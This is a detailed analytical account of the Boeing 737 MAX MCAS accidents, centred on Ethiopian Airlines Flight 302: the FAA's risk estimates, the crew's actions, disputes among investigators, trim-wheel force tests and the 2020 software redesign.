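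The public learned of this a year later, when the House transportation committee released the analysis at a hearing on 11 December 2019. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) described the risk as substantially greater than Boeing or the FAA had publicly indicated at the time. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a result, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten accidents or fewer. He asked why the FAA had let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

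The FAA answered that the directive was an interim measure. The estimate of 15 crashes was for a fleet with no correction, and by December the agency had told pilots what to do and instructed Boeing to address the software. In 2020 it wrote that it had planned a permanent correction from the start, based on what the investigation found. The directive itself was less definite. In it, the FAA wrote that if a final action was later identified, it "might consider further rulemaking then".

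Keeping the fleet in the air therefore depended on how well the directive would work. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), DeFazio told the hearing the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could comply with the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. Crews had little room for error, since the slow response in Boeing's 2012 simulator test had a catastrophic result.

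Even if the FAA was right that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, the risk would be about ten times what certification rules allow. At KNKT's rough figure of one vane failure per million flight hours, one failed response in 100 would mean a crash every 100 million hours. The rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA could accept a higher risk for a few months than for the life of a fleet, but this depended on Boeing finishing the software quickly.

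The estimate of 15 crashes was probably also too low. Spread evenly over the fleet's life, it equals about one crash per 14,000 years of service by a single aircraft. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft in March 2019, so at that rate the chance of a crash in the four months after the directive would have been about one in 100, even without any new instructions to pilots. The crash that occurred in that period may have been bad luck, but more likely the FAA underestimated how often the fault would occur or overestimated how well crews would handle it.

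An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences reviewed the FAA's risk method in 2022 and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian reported that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the panel, although that assessment had prompted the review.

### How the instructions reached pilots

The FAA alerted foreign regulators the day before it sent the directive to all known US owners and operators of the MAX. It published the rule in the Federal Register on 6 December, three days after completing its risk analysis. There it estimated the cost of compliance at one hour's work, or $85, for each of 45 US-registered aircraft. The estimate covered revising the manual but not time for pilots to practise.

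Like the FAA, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through Logipad, an electronic document system for pilots.

The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, criticised Ethiopian Airlines' reliance on Logipad in its comments on the Ethiopian report, published as *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. Logipad was the airline's only means of telling pilots about new systems and procedures, and the airline could not use it to ensure that crews had read and correctly understood the information. The BEA wanted the final report to list this as a contributing factor. The Ethiopian investigators instead blamed the content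 of the bulletin and directive, concluding that they "did not have the intended effect of preventing another MCAS-related accident".

The two criticisms are compatible. The BEA did not show that the Flight 302 pilots had missed the instructions, and the first officer suggested the cutout switches during the flight, which is consistent with his having read them. A test of understanding might have revealed whether pilots knew to trim before using the switches. But the airline could have tested its pilots only on what Boeing and the FAA had written, which did not include the risk that the trim wheel would be immovable.

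In late 2018 Ethiopian Airlines' chief pilot emailed Boeing an "urgent" request for more information, and Boeing declined to answer, citing international rules on accident investigations. AVweb's *Damning New Evidence In Boeing's 737 MAX Response* summarises the emails, which *The New York Times* reported in October 2024. A former NTSB chair disputed Boeing's reading of the rules, saying they should not block critical safety information. According to the Oman Observer, Boeing replied that it had told every MAX operator in November 2018, through bulletins, meetings and emails, how to address an MCAS malfunction.

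According to the Ethiopian investigators, the airline's questions concerned which task a crew should put first, and an answer to one of them could have given pilots better guidance. AirlineRatings' *Ethiopian boss says he still believes in Boeing* quotes Tewolde GebreMariam, the airline's chief executive, as saying after the crash that Boeing should have disclosed more following the Lion Air accident and provided procedures "stronger than what they gave us".

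## Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The pilots of Flight 302 had instructions that neither Lion Air crew had received. On 10 March 2019, four months after the FAA's directive, their aircraft's left AOA sensor failed just after liftoff. The pilots used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, whereas the crew of Flight 043 had needed 3 minutes 40 seconds. But Flight 302 crashed about three minutes later, and investigators from Ethiopia, the United States and France disagree about how much the crew's actions contributed.

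The captain was 29 and had flown 8,122 hours, about half of them on 737s but only 103 on the MAX. The first officer was 25, had flown 361 hours in total and had qualified on the 737 three months earlier. According to Aviation Week, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the pilots knew about the instructions issued after the Lion Air crash.

### From liftoff to the first MCAS command

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) published the fullest accounts of the flight in its *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020) and its final *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The bureau worked from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders and gives times in UTC, three hours behind local time.

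Both AOA vanes read normally during the takeoff roll, whereas the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor had given wrong readings from the start. At 05:38:44, about 50 feet above the runway, the left reading began to diverge from the right. It then jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's. Four seconds later, a caution light came on for the anti-ice system, which includes the heaters that keep ice off the vanes.

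The captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8 and tried twice to engage the autopilot, without success. He asked in Amharic, "What's going on?" but, according to the BEA, nobody answered him.

The third attempt to engage the autopilot worked, at 05:39:23, but the autopilot was using the same false AOA data. The data had raised the calculated minimum speed above the speed the crew had selected, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate towards the false minimum. It also trimmed the stabilizer from 5.6 to 4.6 units. When it disconnected by itself 32 seconds later, the aircraft was descending at 1,400 feet per minute. The captain had already called for the flaps to come up. They finished retracting at 05:40:00, which met the last condition for MCAS to act.

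The engines were still at takeoff thrust, about 94 percent of their rated fan speed. Normally the autothrottle would have switched to climb thrust, but the computer that directs it had detected a difference between the left and right airspeed readings and stopped sending valid commands. The pilots got no alert about this, and their only cue was a display label that read ARM when it should have changed to N1. According to Aviation Week, the crew never touched the throttles.

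### Two corrections and the cutout

The flight data recorder has no channel for MCAS, so the EAIB inferred each activation from the autopilot being off, the flaps being up, and the flight control computer commanding nose-down trim at MCAS's faster rate. The stabilizer's position was recorded directly. The table below uses the EAIB's figures, except for the low point of 0.4 units and the later drift to 2.1, which come from *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the investigation on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

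| Time (UTC) | Event | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, 9 seconds | 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, about 7 seconds | 0.4 units |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 units |
| About 05:40:38 | Crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command; the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 units |
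| 05:40:43 to 05:43:11 | Slow drift with electric trim off | 2.1 units |
| About 05:43:11 | Two brief nose-up trim inputs | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, 5 seconds | 1.0 unit |

During the first command, the captain pulled with a force of about 90 pounds according to the EAIB, or 100 to 125 pounds according to the BEA. But he did not use the thumb switches until five seconds after the command ended, and then for only two seconds. His second correction was much longer and completely cancelled the second command, but most of the first remained. Together, the two commands moved the stabilizer 4.4 degrees nose-down, and he trimmed back 2.1 degrees.

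The first officer then asked twice, "Stab trim cut-out?" and the captain told him to do it. At that moment the aircraft was flying at 332 knots and the captain was pulling back on the control column with 80 pounds of force. The stabilizer was 2.3 degrees further nose-down than when the autopilot had disconnected. The captain would have needed 11 or 12 more seconds to return it to that position with the thumb switches at their usual rate.

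The recording registers a thumb-switch command only while both cutout switches are in the normal position. The nine-second input could therefore have ended because the captain released the switch or because the first officer cut the power while the captain was still trimming. According to the EAIB, the captain stopped first, just after a ground-proximity warning ended. The BEA places the cutout during the nine seconds of trimming, which would mean that the crew interrupted a correction that was working.

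The position of the cutout switches is also an inference, though a strong one. The recorder logs the computer's trim commands regardless of the switches' position. At 05:40:43 it logged a nose-down command of the length expected from MCAS, but the stabilizer did not respond, so at least one switch must have been in cutout, which on the MAX is enough to disable electric trim.

### Two and a half minutes without electric trim

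With MCAS disconnected, the pilots held the nose up by pulling on the control columns. Until 05:43:11 they pulled with an average force of 94 pounds, well above the 75-pound certification limit. The nose rose when both men pulled and fell when only one did. By then they had climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield.

At 05:41:21 the airspeed on the first officer's side passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots, and the overspeed warning sounded until the end of the flight. The speed then settled between 360 and 375 knots. Both pilots mentioned it, but neither reduced thrust. The captain's instruments were confusing. His display read up to 25 knots low, and while the overspeed warning sounded, the stick shaker was still warning that he was flying too slowly and the minimum-speed band covered his whole speed scale.

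The evidence that the crew tried to turn the trim wheel by hand comes almost entirely from the voice recording. At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer replied that it was not and asked, "shall I try manually?" The captain agreed. A click followed, which the EAIB said resembled the sound of the wheel's folding handle coming out. The first officer said "Trim up" and, about four seconds later, said that it was not working.

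When the first officer first said "not working", he probably meant the thumb switches, which the crew had cut power to more than a minute earlier. The second time, after the click, he most likely meant the wheel. According to SKYbrary, however, the voice recording does not make clear which control the pilots had tried. The recording also does not show how hard he turned the wheel, whether he turned it the right way or whether it moved at all. Any attempt had no useful effect, because the data show that the stabilizer never moved nose-up during this period and crept down by 0.2 units. Later measurements of the force needed to turn the wheel at high speed make his account believable.

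The first officer's attempt to turn the trim wheel was very short. A longer one would have been difficult because the captain could not hold the nose up alone, and the first officer could not help him pull while turning the wheel. Seconds later, the captain was asking him to "keep with me" on the column.

At 05:42:10 the captain decided to return to Addis Ababa. He then had the first officer check the caution light, and both read out "left alpha vane", another name for the left AOA sensor. They now knew which sensor was faulty, but nothing in the published transcript suggests that either connected the fault with the trim.

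### The return of electric power

At 05:43:04 the captain said that the pitch was not enough, and four seconds later he said, "Put them up." The EAIB notes that the voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cutout switches being turned back on. The captain asked for the autopilot, which again did not engage. At about the same time, the flight data recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, which it could not have done unless both cutout switches were back in the normal position. The crew had therefore almost certainly restored power, although no channel recorded this directly.

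The crew's reason for restoring power is much less clear. The usual explanation, reported by The Independent, is that they wanted to correct the stabilizer with the electric switches. But the captain asked for the autopilot two seconds after "Put them up", so he may have wanted power for that instead. The two trim inputs were brief, which is consistent with this.

Those inputs moved the stabilizer from 2.1 to 2.3 units at about 367 knots, so the electric motor could still move it after the attempt by hand had failed. Holding the switch longer might have recovered most of the lost trim within about 12 seconds, and MCAS could not have acted while the switch was held. Instead, the fourth MCAS command began about five seconds after the last input and moved the trim to 1.0 unit.

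As that command ended, the pilots' combined pull fell from 100 to 78 pounds over three and a half seconds, and the nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The main text of the final report says they then pulled with up to 180 pounds of force, although its summary gives 110 pounds. The nose kept falling. The recordings stopped at 05:43:44, with the aircraft 40 degrees nose-down, flying at 500 knots and descending at more than 33,000 feet per minute.

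### Three agencies and one flight

The EAIB's final report, published on 23 December 2022, named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause and called MCAS's activation "unrecoverable". According to SKYbrary, all ten of the report's contributing factors concern MCAS, the cockpit alerts or what Boeing told pilots and airlines, and none concerns the crew or Ethiopian Airlines.

The NTSB and the BEA accept that MCAS played a central part, but they object to the omission of the pilots' role. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered using the procedures that existed at the time, and it wanted their inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of thrust added as a second cause. It also wanted the airline's failure to prepare its crews listed as a contributing factor.

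The NTSB and the BEA had both asked the EAIB to append their comments to its report. After the EAIB left out the NTSB's comments, the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself on 27 December (NTSB, 2022). The BEA published its comments a week later, complaining that the Ethiopian report linked to a different version from the one it had asked the EAIB to append.

The BEA mainly criticises the crew's actions in the 76 seconds between the start of the stick shaker and the first MCAS command. The memorised procedure for a stall warning begins with holding the column firmly and disconnecting both the autopilot and the autothrottle. The captain lowered the nose, as the procedure requires, but left the autothrottle on and tried three times to engage the autopilot. The crew also never began the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which calls for a pitch of 10 degrees and 80 percent thrust when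 the flaps are out. The BEA thinks the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and links this to his inexperience, although he was the one who proposed using the cutout switches.

This is the BEA's strongest point. At 80 percent thrust the aircraft would have gained speed more slowly, reducing the forces on the column and the trim wheel. MCAS could still have activated once the flaps were up, but the crew would have dealt with it in better conditions.

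The EAIB attributed the crew's departures from procedure to the situation, writing that an extremely unusual situation "can lead to a total loss of understanding". It also argued that Boeing's recommended stall training did not match what the pilots faced. According to Aviation Week, pilots usually practised with the autothrottle already off, and the training did not cover a stall warning during departure. This helps explain why the captain did not disconnect the autothrottle, but not why neither pilot reduced thrust during more than two minutes of overspeed warning.

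The agencies disagree even about what the pilots could see. The EAIB says the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE messages never appeared. The flight data recorder does not record them, and neither pilot mentioned them. The BEA and the NTSB reply that the conditions for both messages were met, which Boeing's engineering simulator confirmed. The two airspeeds differed by 21 knots when MCAS first acted, well above the 5-knot threshold, so the messages very probably did appear. The BEA takes the pilots' silence to mean that they did not notice the messages. If the BEA is right, the Ethiopian bureau's wider argument about overload is better supported by the pilots missing the messages than by its claim that the messages never appeared.

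The voice transcript is also disputed. The NTSB says that the full international team agreed on an original version, and that the EAIB then removed important statements and added commentary on its own. The BEA says some of the missing passages showed the first officer's difficulties. In the published version, four of the times listed in the last 70 seconds have no words or sounds beside them, including 05:43:09, immediately after "Put them up". This makes it harder to say firmly why the crew restored power.

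None of the three agencies was free of outside interests. Ethiopian Airlines and the Ethiopian regulator were technical advisers to the EAIB, while Boeing and the FAA advised the NTSB. The BEA's position is somewhat harder to attribute to national loyalty, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. The recorded trim, thrust and speed also support the BEA's main criticisms, even without the disputed parts of the transcript.

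### Why the sensor failed

In January, NTSB (2023) added a second set of comments, about the sensor. According to the NTSB, the EAIB had concluded that electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production made the sensor's heater fail, which led to the false readings. The NTSB and the BEA instead believe that an object, most likely a bird, struck the vane and broke it off.

The EAIB had some circumstantial evidence. Pilots had reported erratic altitude and vertical speed readings from early December 2018, less than three weeks after delivery, and an unwanted roll under autopilot. A few days before the crash, a fault shut down the auxiliary power unit, the small engine in the tail that supplies electricity on the ground. The captain's power outlet had also stopped working. The EAIB pointed out that a bird strike could not explain any of these faults and that witnesses at the airport reported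 no bird remains.

The case for an impact is stronger. The BEA cites wind tunnel tests, modelling and failure analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, which found only one scenario that fitted the data. In that scenario, an object separated the vane at its hub and broke the heater wires. Investigators presented these results to the EAIB in September 2019, but the NTSB says the final report left out its evidence. An impact accounts for the sudden jump in the reading and the anti-ice warning four seconds later. A failed heater alone would explain the warning, but it is hard to see why it would have swung the reading by some 60 degrees in under a second.

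The earlier faults involved other equipment, and according to the EAIB itself, none of the December faults recurred after maintenance. The bureau's explanation also fits poorly with a statement by Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges. According to the Ethiopian news agency ENA (2022), she said the final report confirmed that nothing was wrong before takeoff.

The cause of the false reading affects how much blame falls on Boeing's manufacturing, but it matters little for judging the design of MCAS, which would have acted on the reading regardless.

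### Did the crew follow the directive?

Soon after the preliminary report of April 2019, commentators took opposite positions on the crew's actions, each of which fits a different part of the flight. The Independent wrote that the crew had "correctly" used the cutout switches and that the manual override had then failed. Leeham News' *Cordell Case for Pilot Error* (2019), an analysis by outside authors, blamed two fatal mistakes: mismanaging thrust and airspeed, and departing from procedure.

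| Instruction | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autopilot | It had disconnected itself; the captain tried to engage it again three minutes later |
| Control pitch with the column, and with electric trim "as required" | Pulled hard, but trimmed back slightly less than half of what MCAS had applied |
| Move the cutout switches | Did so after two MCAS commands |
| Trim by hand | Tried for a few seconds without success |
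| Leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight | Restored electric power after about two and a half minutes |

The crew recognised the fault and took the main action that the directive called for, faster than either Lion Air crew. The NTSB criticised them for using too little electric trim before doing so. They did use too little, which is why they later needed the manual trim wheel, which would not turn. But the criticism is weaker as a charge that they disobeyed the directive, because the directive had left that step optional.

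The BEA adds that pilots in the engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim for as long as the column was heavy. Those pilots were taking part in an investigation of MCAS, so they largely knew what to expect. The first officer of Flight 610 and the captain of Flight 302 did not trim that way in real emergencies. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would trim this way, so a fuller account of the Ethiopian crew's performance would also have strengthened the EAIB's case against Boeing. The NTSB made the related argument that designers cannot allow for human behaviour in an emergency unless investigators examine it closely.

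Restoring power clearly breached the directive and gave MCAS the chance to act again, but by then the crew had tried the last step on the list and it had failed. Complying would have meant flying back and landing while pulling on the control columns with a combined force of more than 90 pounds, unless they could make the aircraft easier to hold. The strongest criticism of the crew is that they did not do this by slowing down, since the throttles worked throughout and the overspeed warning was genuine. But the thrust instructions that the BEA cites came from the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed, and the directive's added text did not tell pilots to slow down.

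## Why the trim wheel could not be turned at high speed

The first officer of Flight 302 stopped trying to turn the trim wheel after about four seconds. Later tests suggest that he could not have moved it with one hand. They also suggest that the wheel was so hard to turn because the pilots were pulling on the control columns, which was keeping the aircraft in the air.

### How pulling the column loads the jackscrew

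The trim wheel and the electric motor turn the same jackscrew, a long threaded rod that holds the front of the stabilizer. Lemme wrote in Satcom Guru's *Stabilizer Trim* (2018) that a crew has "ultimate authority" over the stabilizer by grabbing the wheel. That may be true of stopping the stabilizer, but to move it back, a pilot also has to overcome the air pressing on the tail.

In April 2019, Lemme explained on Satcom Guru how the elevators load the jackscrew. The jackscrew raises the aircraft's nose by pulling the front of the stabilizer down. If the stabilizer is too far nose-down and a pilot is pulling the column to stay level, the elevators swing up and the air pushes the back of the tail down. The stabilizer pivots like a seesaw between the jackscrew and the elevators, so its front edge pushes up on the jackscrew. The pilot turning the trim wheel has to wind the front edge down against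 that force.

A larger mistrim needs more elevator to hold the nose up, which increases the load. The load also grows with the square of the airspeed, so for the same mistrim it is about 2.4 times as great at 340 knots as at 220.

Lemme redrew the airflow and pivot in his diagrams after readers questioned them, so the diagrams are only a rough guide to the size of the forces. But others had noticed the same conflict between the control column and the trim wheel. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* mentions that the YouTube channel Mentour Pilot had recreated the conditions with Leeham News.

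The two pilots were therefore working against each other. If the one at the column relaxed, the wheel would become easier to turn, but the nose would drop.

### The simulator trials in Addis Ababa

In July 2019 the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau tested the trim wheel in a MAX training simulator, using the accident flight's weight, balance and weather. One pilot held the aircraft level at 10,000 feet while the other tried to give the wheel two full turns. If one pilot could not move it, both tried together.

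The table shows the results with the stabilizer at 2.5 units (one unit is one degree), close to its position when the first officer tried the wheel.

| Speed | Setting for level flight with no pull | Mistrim | Result | Turns needed to get back in trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 knots | 6.8 units | 4.3 units | Barely movable; less than one turn | 64.5 |
| 250 knots | 6.2 units | 3.7 units | Not movable | 55.5 |
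| 300 knots | 5.3 units | 2.8 units | Not movable | 42 |

At 220 knots the pilots also tried smaller mistrims. With 2.3 units they completed both turns with some difficulty, but with 3.3 units they could not.

In the trials, the smallest mistrim at which the wheel stuck was 2.8 units, at 300 knots. The investigators reported no attempts with smaller mistrims at 250 or 300 knots, so the point at which the wheel becomes immovable at those speeds is unknown. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* summarised the result as a wheel that was "not movable" above 220 knots with a mistrim of 2.5 degrees or more, but 2.5 was the stabilizer's setting, and the mistrim was larger in all three runs.

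Flight 302 was flying faster than any of these runs, at 360 to 375 knots, and the investigators estimated its mistrim at about 2.5 units. That is slightly less than in the 300-knot run, but the same mistrim produces about one and a half times as much load at 365 knots as at 300.

The bureau also used the simulator to examine what would have happened if the crew had kept pulling on the control column. Two pilots together could raise the nose to between 5 and 10 degrees, but found the force unbearable for the time they had to hold it. One pilot then tried and failed to return and land with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, electric trim off and thrust adjusted by hand. The bureau does not explain why the attempt failed, and one attempt in a training simulator is limited evidence. Still, it suggests that leaving the switches in cutout, as the FAA's directive required, might not have saved Flight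 302 once the aircraft was that far out of trim.

### Measuring the force on Boeing's test rig

In December 2019 the Ethiopian investigators went to Seattle with the NTSB, the BEA, the FAA and Boeing to try the trim wheel on a Boeing test rig that reproduces the flight controls. They found that the rig, on its ground setting, matched the real aircraft very closely.

| Condition | Force on the wheel | What the participants found |
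|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9.3 pounds | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 pounds | Harder, but possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | Jerky and much harder; 15 turns would be tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units of mistrim | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand; possible but awkward with two |

These figures fit the expected effect of speed fairly well. About 9 pounds of the force is there even when the aircraft is standing still, presumably because of friction. Subtracting it leaves 6 pounds at 250 knots and 12 at 340, so the remaining force doubles. If it grew with the square of the speed, it would increase about 1.85 times.

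The rig could not simulate more than 1.5 units of mistrim, so nobody could test the 2.5 units on Flight 302. The force can be roughly estimated from the last test, in which Boeing expected 35 pounds. That is 14 more than with the aircraft in trim, or about 9 pounds for each unit of mistrim. If the force keeps rising at that rate, 2.5 units at 340 knots would require about 44 pounds. Boeing calculated 42 to 53 pounds for the moment when the first officer tried the wheel, according to Aviation Week.

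The investigators concluded that the first officer meant the wheel was too hard to move when he said it was "not working". Some participants were surprised by how hard it was to move, even at the smaller mistrim. Using two hands might have moved it on Flight 302, but the rig tests could not confirm this, and the first officer was also needed on the control column.

### Forty turns, and the effect of slowing down

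Even if the pilots had been able to turn the wheel, trimming by hand would have been slow, because each degree of trim takes about 15 turns. MCAS spins the wheel about four times a second, so it completes a full 2.5-degree command in a little over nine seconds. A pilot making one turn a second, which would be fast against these forces, would need 38 seconds to undo it. At that pace, the first officer's four-second attempt would have recovered only about a quarter of a degree.

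The FAA and the BEA both blamed the heavy wheel on mistrim combined with excessive airspeed, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

Slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the force needed would have fallen by a smaller proportion than the square of the speed. As an aircraft slows, it needs a more nose-up stabilizer setting to stay in trim, so a stabilizer stuck too far nose-down becomes further out of trim. In the simulator, a stabilizer at 2.5 units was 2.8 units out of trim at 300 knots and 4.3 units out at 220 knots.

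The rig's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that slowing from 340 to 220 knots would reduce the force on the wheel from about 44 pounds to about 31 but increase the number of turns from 38 to about 65. This agrees with the simulator trials, in which the wheel was still barely movable at 220 knots.

Boeing later proposed a note in the 737's operating manual advising crews to consider slowing down to reduce the load. The pilots' union ALPA objected that the note did not include a specific target speed, according to Aviation Week's *Input On Proposed MAX Changes Spotlight Broader 737 Fleet Issues*. The union was also concerned about wording that both pilots might need to turn the wheel together, which would be difficult if one had to hold the column.

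Some pilots suspected that the wheel had become harder to turn because Boeing had reduced its diameter by about an inch, which would cut its leverage by a little over 10 percent, but this is unconfirmed. If true, a pilot who had to apply 45 pounds of force to the newer wheel would have needed roughly 40 on the older one. That difference could matter to a pilot at the limit of their strength, but it would not explain most of the difficulty.

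### Releasing the column to free the wheel

Boeing had once taught pilots how to deal with a stabilizer too heavily loaded to trim by hand. Satcom Guru reproduces a passage about the 707, an earlier Boeing jet, from the May 1961 issue of the company's *Airliner* magazine. In it, Boeing told pilots to correct the aircraft's attitude with the column, then "relax stick force again and crank in more trim", and to repeat this until the stabilizer was in the right place.

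A training manual for the 737-200, dated February 1982, called this the "roller coaster" technique. It was for use when other methods had failed. For an aircraft that needed nose-up trim, the steps were:

1. Pull the nose well above the horizon with the elevators.
2. Slowly relax the pull on the column.
3. Turn the trim wheel nose-up while the nose falls below the horizon.
4. Pull up again and repeat until the aircraft is in trim.

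The technique works because relaxing the column lets the elevators return towards neutral, which removes much of the load from the jackscrew. The pilot then has a few seconds to turn the wheel before having to pull up again.

A similar problem could affect powered trim on other early jets. In the 1967 book *Handling the Big Jets*, D. P. Davies warned that a very high load on the elevator could stall the stabilizer's drive. He advised pilots to keep the trim button pressed and slowly ease off the stick.

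The training manual for the 737 NG kept little of this advice. It mentioned relieving the air loads in extreme cases but did not explain that this can mean letting go of the column. It also advised pilots to speed up or slow down towards the speed at which the aircraft would be in trim. With Flight 302's mistrim, that meant speeding up, although the aircraft was already beyond its speed limit. A pilot who had never learned the older technique was unlikely to work it out from this passage, especially as the technique goes against the instinct to keep pulling when the nose is low.

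The technique also needs height. Flight 302 was 1,500 feet above the airfield when its crew cut off electric trim. When the pilots pulled less hard on the columns near the end of the flight, the rate of descent rose from 100 to more than 5,000 feet per minute in three and a half seconds. MCAS was still trimming nose-down for the first second, so the weaker pull was not the only cause. But at 5,000 feet per minute, an aircraft loses 1,500 feet in 18 seconds, less than half the time needed for 38 turns at one turn a second.

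By the time the crew restored electric power, they had climbed to 6,200 feet above the airfield. The technique might have been possible at that height, but it would have been dangerous because the airfield is 7,656 feet above sea level and the aircraft had only just reached about 14,000 feet, the minimum safe altitude for the area. The pilots would also have had to raise the nose well above the horizon first, and even when they pulled together, they had never raised it above about 7 degrees.

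### What the regulators tested afterwards

In a certification document issued in February 2016, before either crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) noted that pilots might have to use the trim wheel instead of the thumb switches above 230 knots with the flaps retracted. A Reuters story carried by SABC News reports that EASA accepted this partly because procedures and training would "clearly explain" these "unusual" situations. But they did not appear in the copy of American Airlines' flight manual that Reuters saw.

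EASA was probably concerned with the limited range of the thumb switches, which cannot move the stabilizer below about 3.9 units with the flaps up. At high speed an aircraft may need a lower setting. The pilot would then be turning the wheel on an aircraft already nearly in trim, which is much easier than correcting a large mistrim. EASA therefore did not anticipate what happened on Flight 302 when it set the 2016 condition, although a proper explanation might have made pilots more familiar with the wheel.

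After the crashes, the FAA asked an independent board of experts to examine the redesigned MAX. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) records that the wheel was supposed to be usable in the conditions the Ethiopian crew had faced, though with high force. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the wheel forces accurately, so the board asked Boeing for its own data. Those data showed forces of more than 50 pounds within the aircraft's normal and operational limits.

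US rules set force limits in pounds for the control column but not for the trim wheel. For the wheel, they require only that controlling an aircraft not take "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Boeing submitted a report on the wheel forces in June 2020, and the board accepted it as showing that the MAX met this standard throughout its certified range of flight.

In its own evaluation, the FAA analysed how the force needed to turn the wheel varied with airspeed and mistrim, and used tests of men and women of different builds to find out how much force people could apply. Its pilots then flew the aircraft at speeds up to the maximum operating limit, checking the forces and whether they could still control it. According to the FAA, the tests included mistrims well beyond anything a failure of the new MCAS could cause. It concluded that the forces were acceptable and made no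 changes to the manual trim system.

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) reached the same conclusion, provided that crews had the updated procedures and training. EASA's pilots had taken part in all the relevant tests except those for one type of failure. For that one, the agency relied partly on other regulators because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator, and it planned to finish the work after the MAX returned to service.

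The FAA's explanation gives no figures for the wheel forces or the strength of the test subjects, so it is hard to tell how much margin a weaker pilot would have. Boeing's figure of more than 50 pounds is as high as most of the range it calculated for Flight 302, and people on the rig could not turn the wheel with one hand at 30 to 40 pounds. The FAA may have considered it acceptable for a pilot to need both hands or help from the other pilot. That would be reasonable if the aircraft were easy to hold level while the wheel was being turned, and the new limit on mistrim was meant to ensure this.

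The FAA acknowledged that the original MAX had no such limit. The flight tests stopped at the maximum operating speed, and Flight 302 was flying 20 to 35 knots faster than that when the first officer tried the wheel. The tests therefore do not contradict the Ethiopian results or show that the wheel was an adequate fallback on the aircraft that crashed.

The 737 NG's record and design support keeping the manual trim wheel on an aircraft that cannot get so far out of trim. The NG had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS, and its column cutout would normally have stopped automatic nose-down trim before the mistrim became so large.

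## The MCAS redesign and the 2020 return to service

The FAA let the MAX fly again on 20 November 2020, after a grounding of just over 20 months. Boeing's new software makes it very unlikely that a faulty vane will trigger MCAS, and it limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer if one does. It gives pilots no new control for stopping MCAS. The FAA received about 230 comments on its draft rule. Several asked for such a control, or for the return of the NG controls that Boeing had removed from the MAX, and the FAA refused all of these requests.

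### Four changes to the software

Boeing had most of the redesign ready early. Within three weeks of the second crash, AIN's *Boeing Details 737 Max Updates* (2019) reported the company's promise that MCAS would never command more stabilizer movement than pilots could counteract by pulling back on the control column. According to the FAA, the first efforts dealt with when MCAS activated and reset. A wider review of the Speed Trim System then found a rare computer failure that required quick pilot action, and Boeing added a check between the two flight control computers.

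| Weakness of the original software | Change |
|---|---|
| One false AOA reading could start MCAS | The computers compare both vanes and shut MCAS down if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Releasing a thumb switch reset MCAS, so its commands repeated | MCAS can activate only once each time the AOA rises above the threshold |
| Each command moved the stabilizer a further amount from wherever it stood | MCAS stops at a position that leaves pilots enough elevator to control pitch with the column |
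| A fault in one computer could drive the trim motor | Each computer checks the other's trim commands |

Both computers now receive and compare the readings from both AOA vanes. If the readings stay more than 5.5 degrees apart for a set time, the software turns off the whole Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and lights a SPEED TRIM FAIL warning. Boeing based the 5.5 degrees on the sensors' tolerances and on the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose when the flaps are up.

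With two vanes, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which vane is wrong. Many commenters, including the British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) and the families of people killed on Flight 302, wanted a third vane so that the software could reject a reading that disagreed with the other two. The FAA answered that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. At high AOA the column would then feel lighter than the rules normally allow, but a pilot could still push it forward and lower the nose. That is a good reason to let MCAS shut down after one failure, but a bad vane also causes false speeds, altitudes and stall warnings, which the 2020 changes did not fix.

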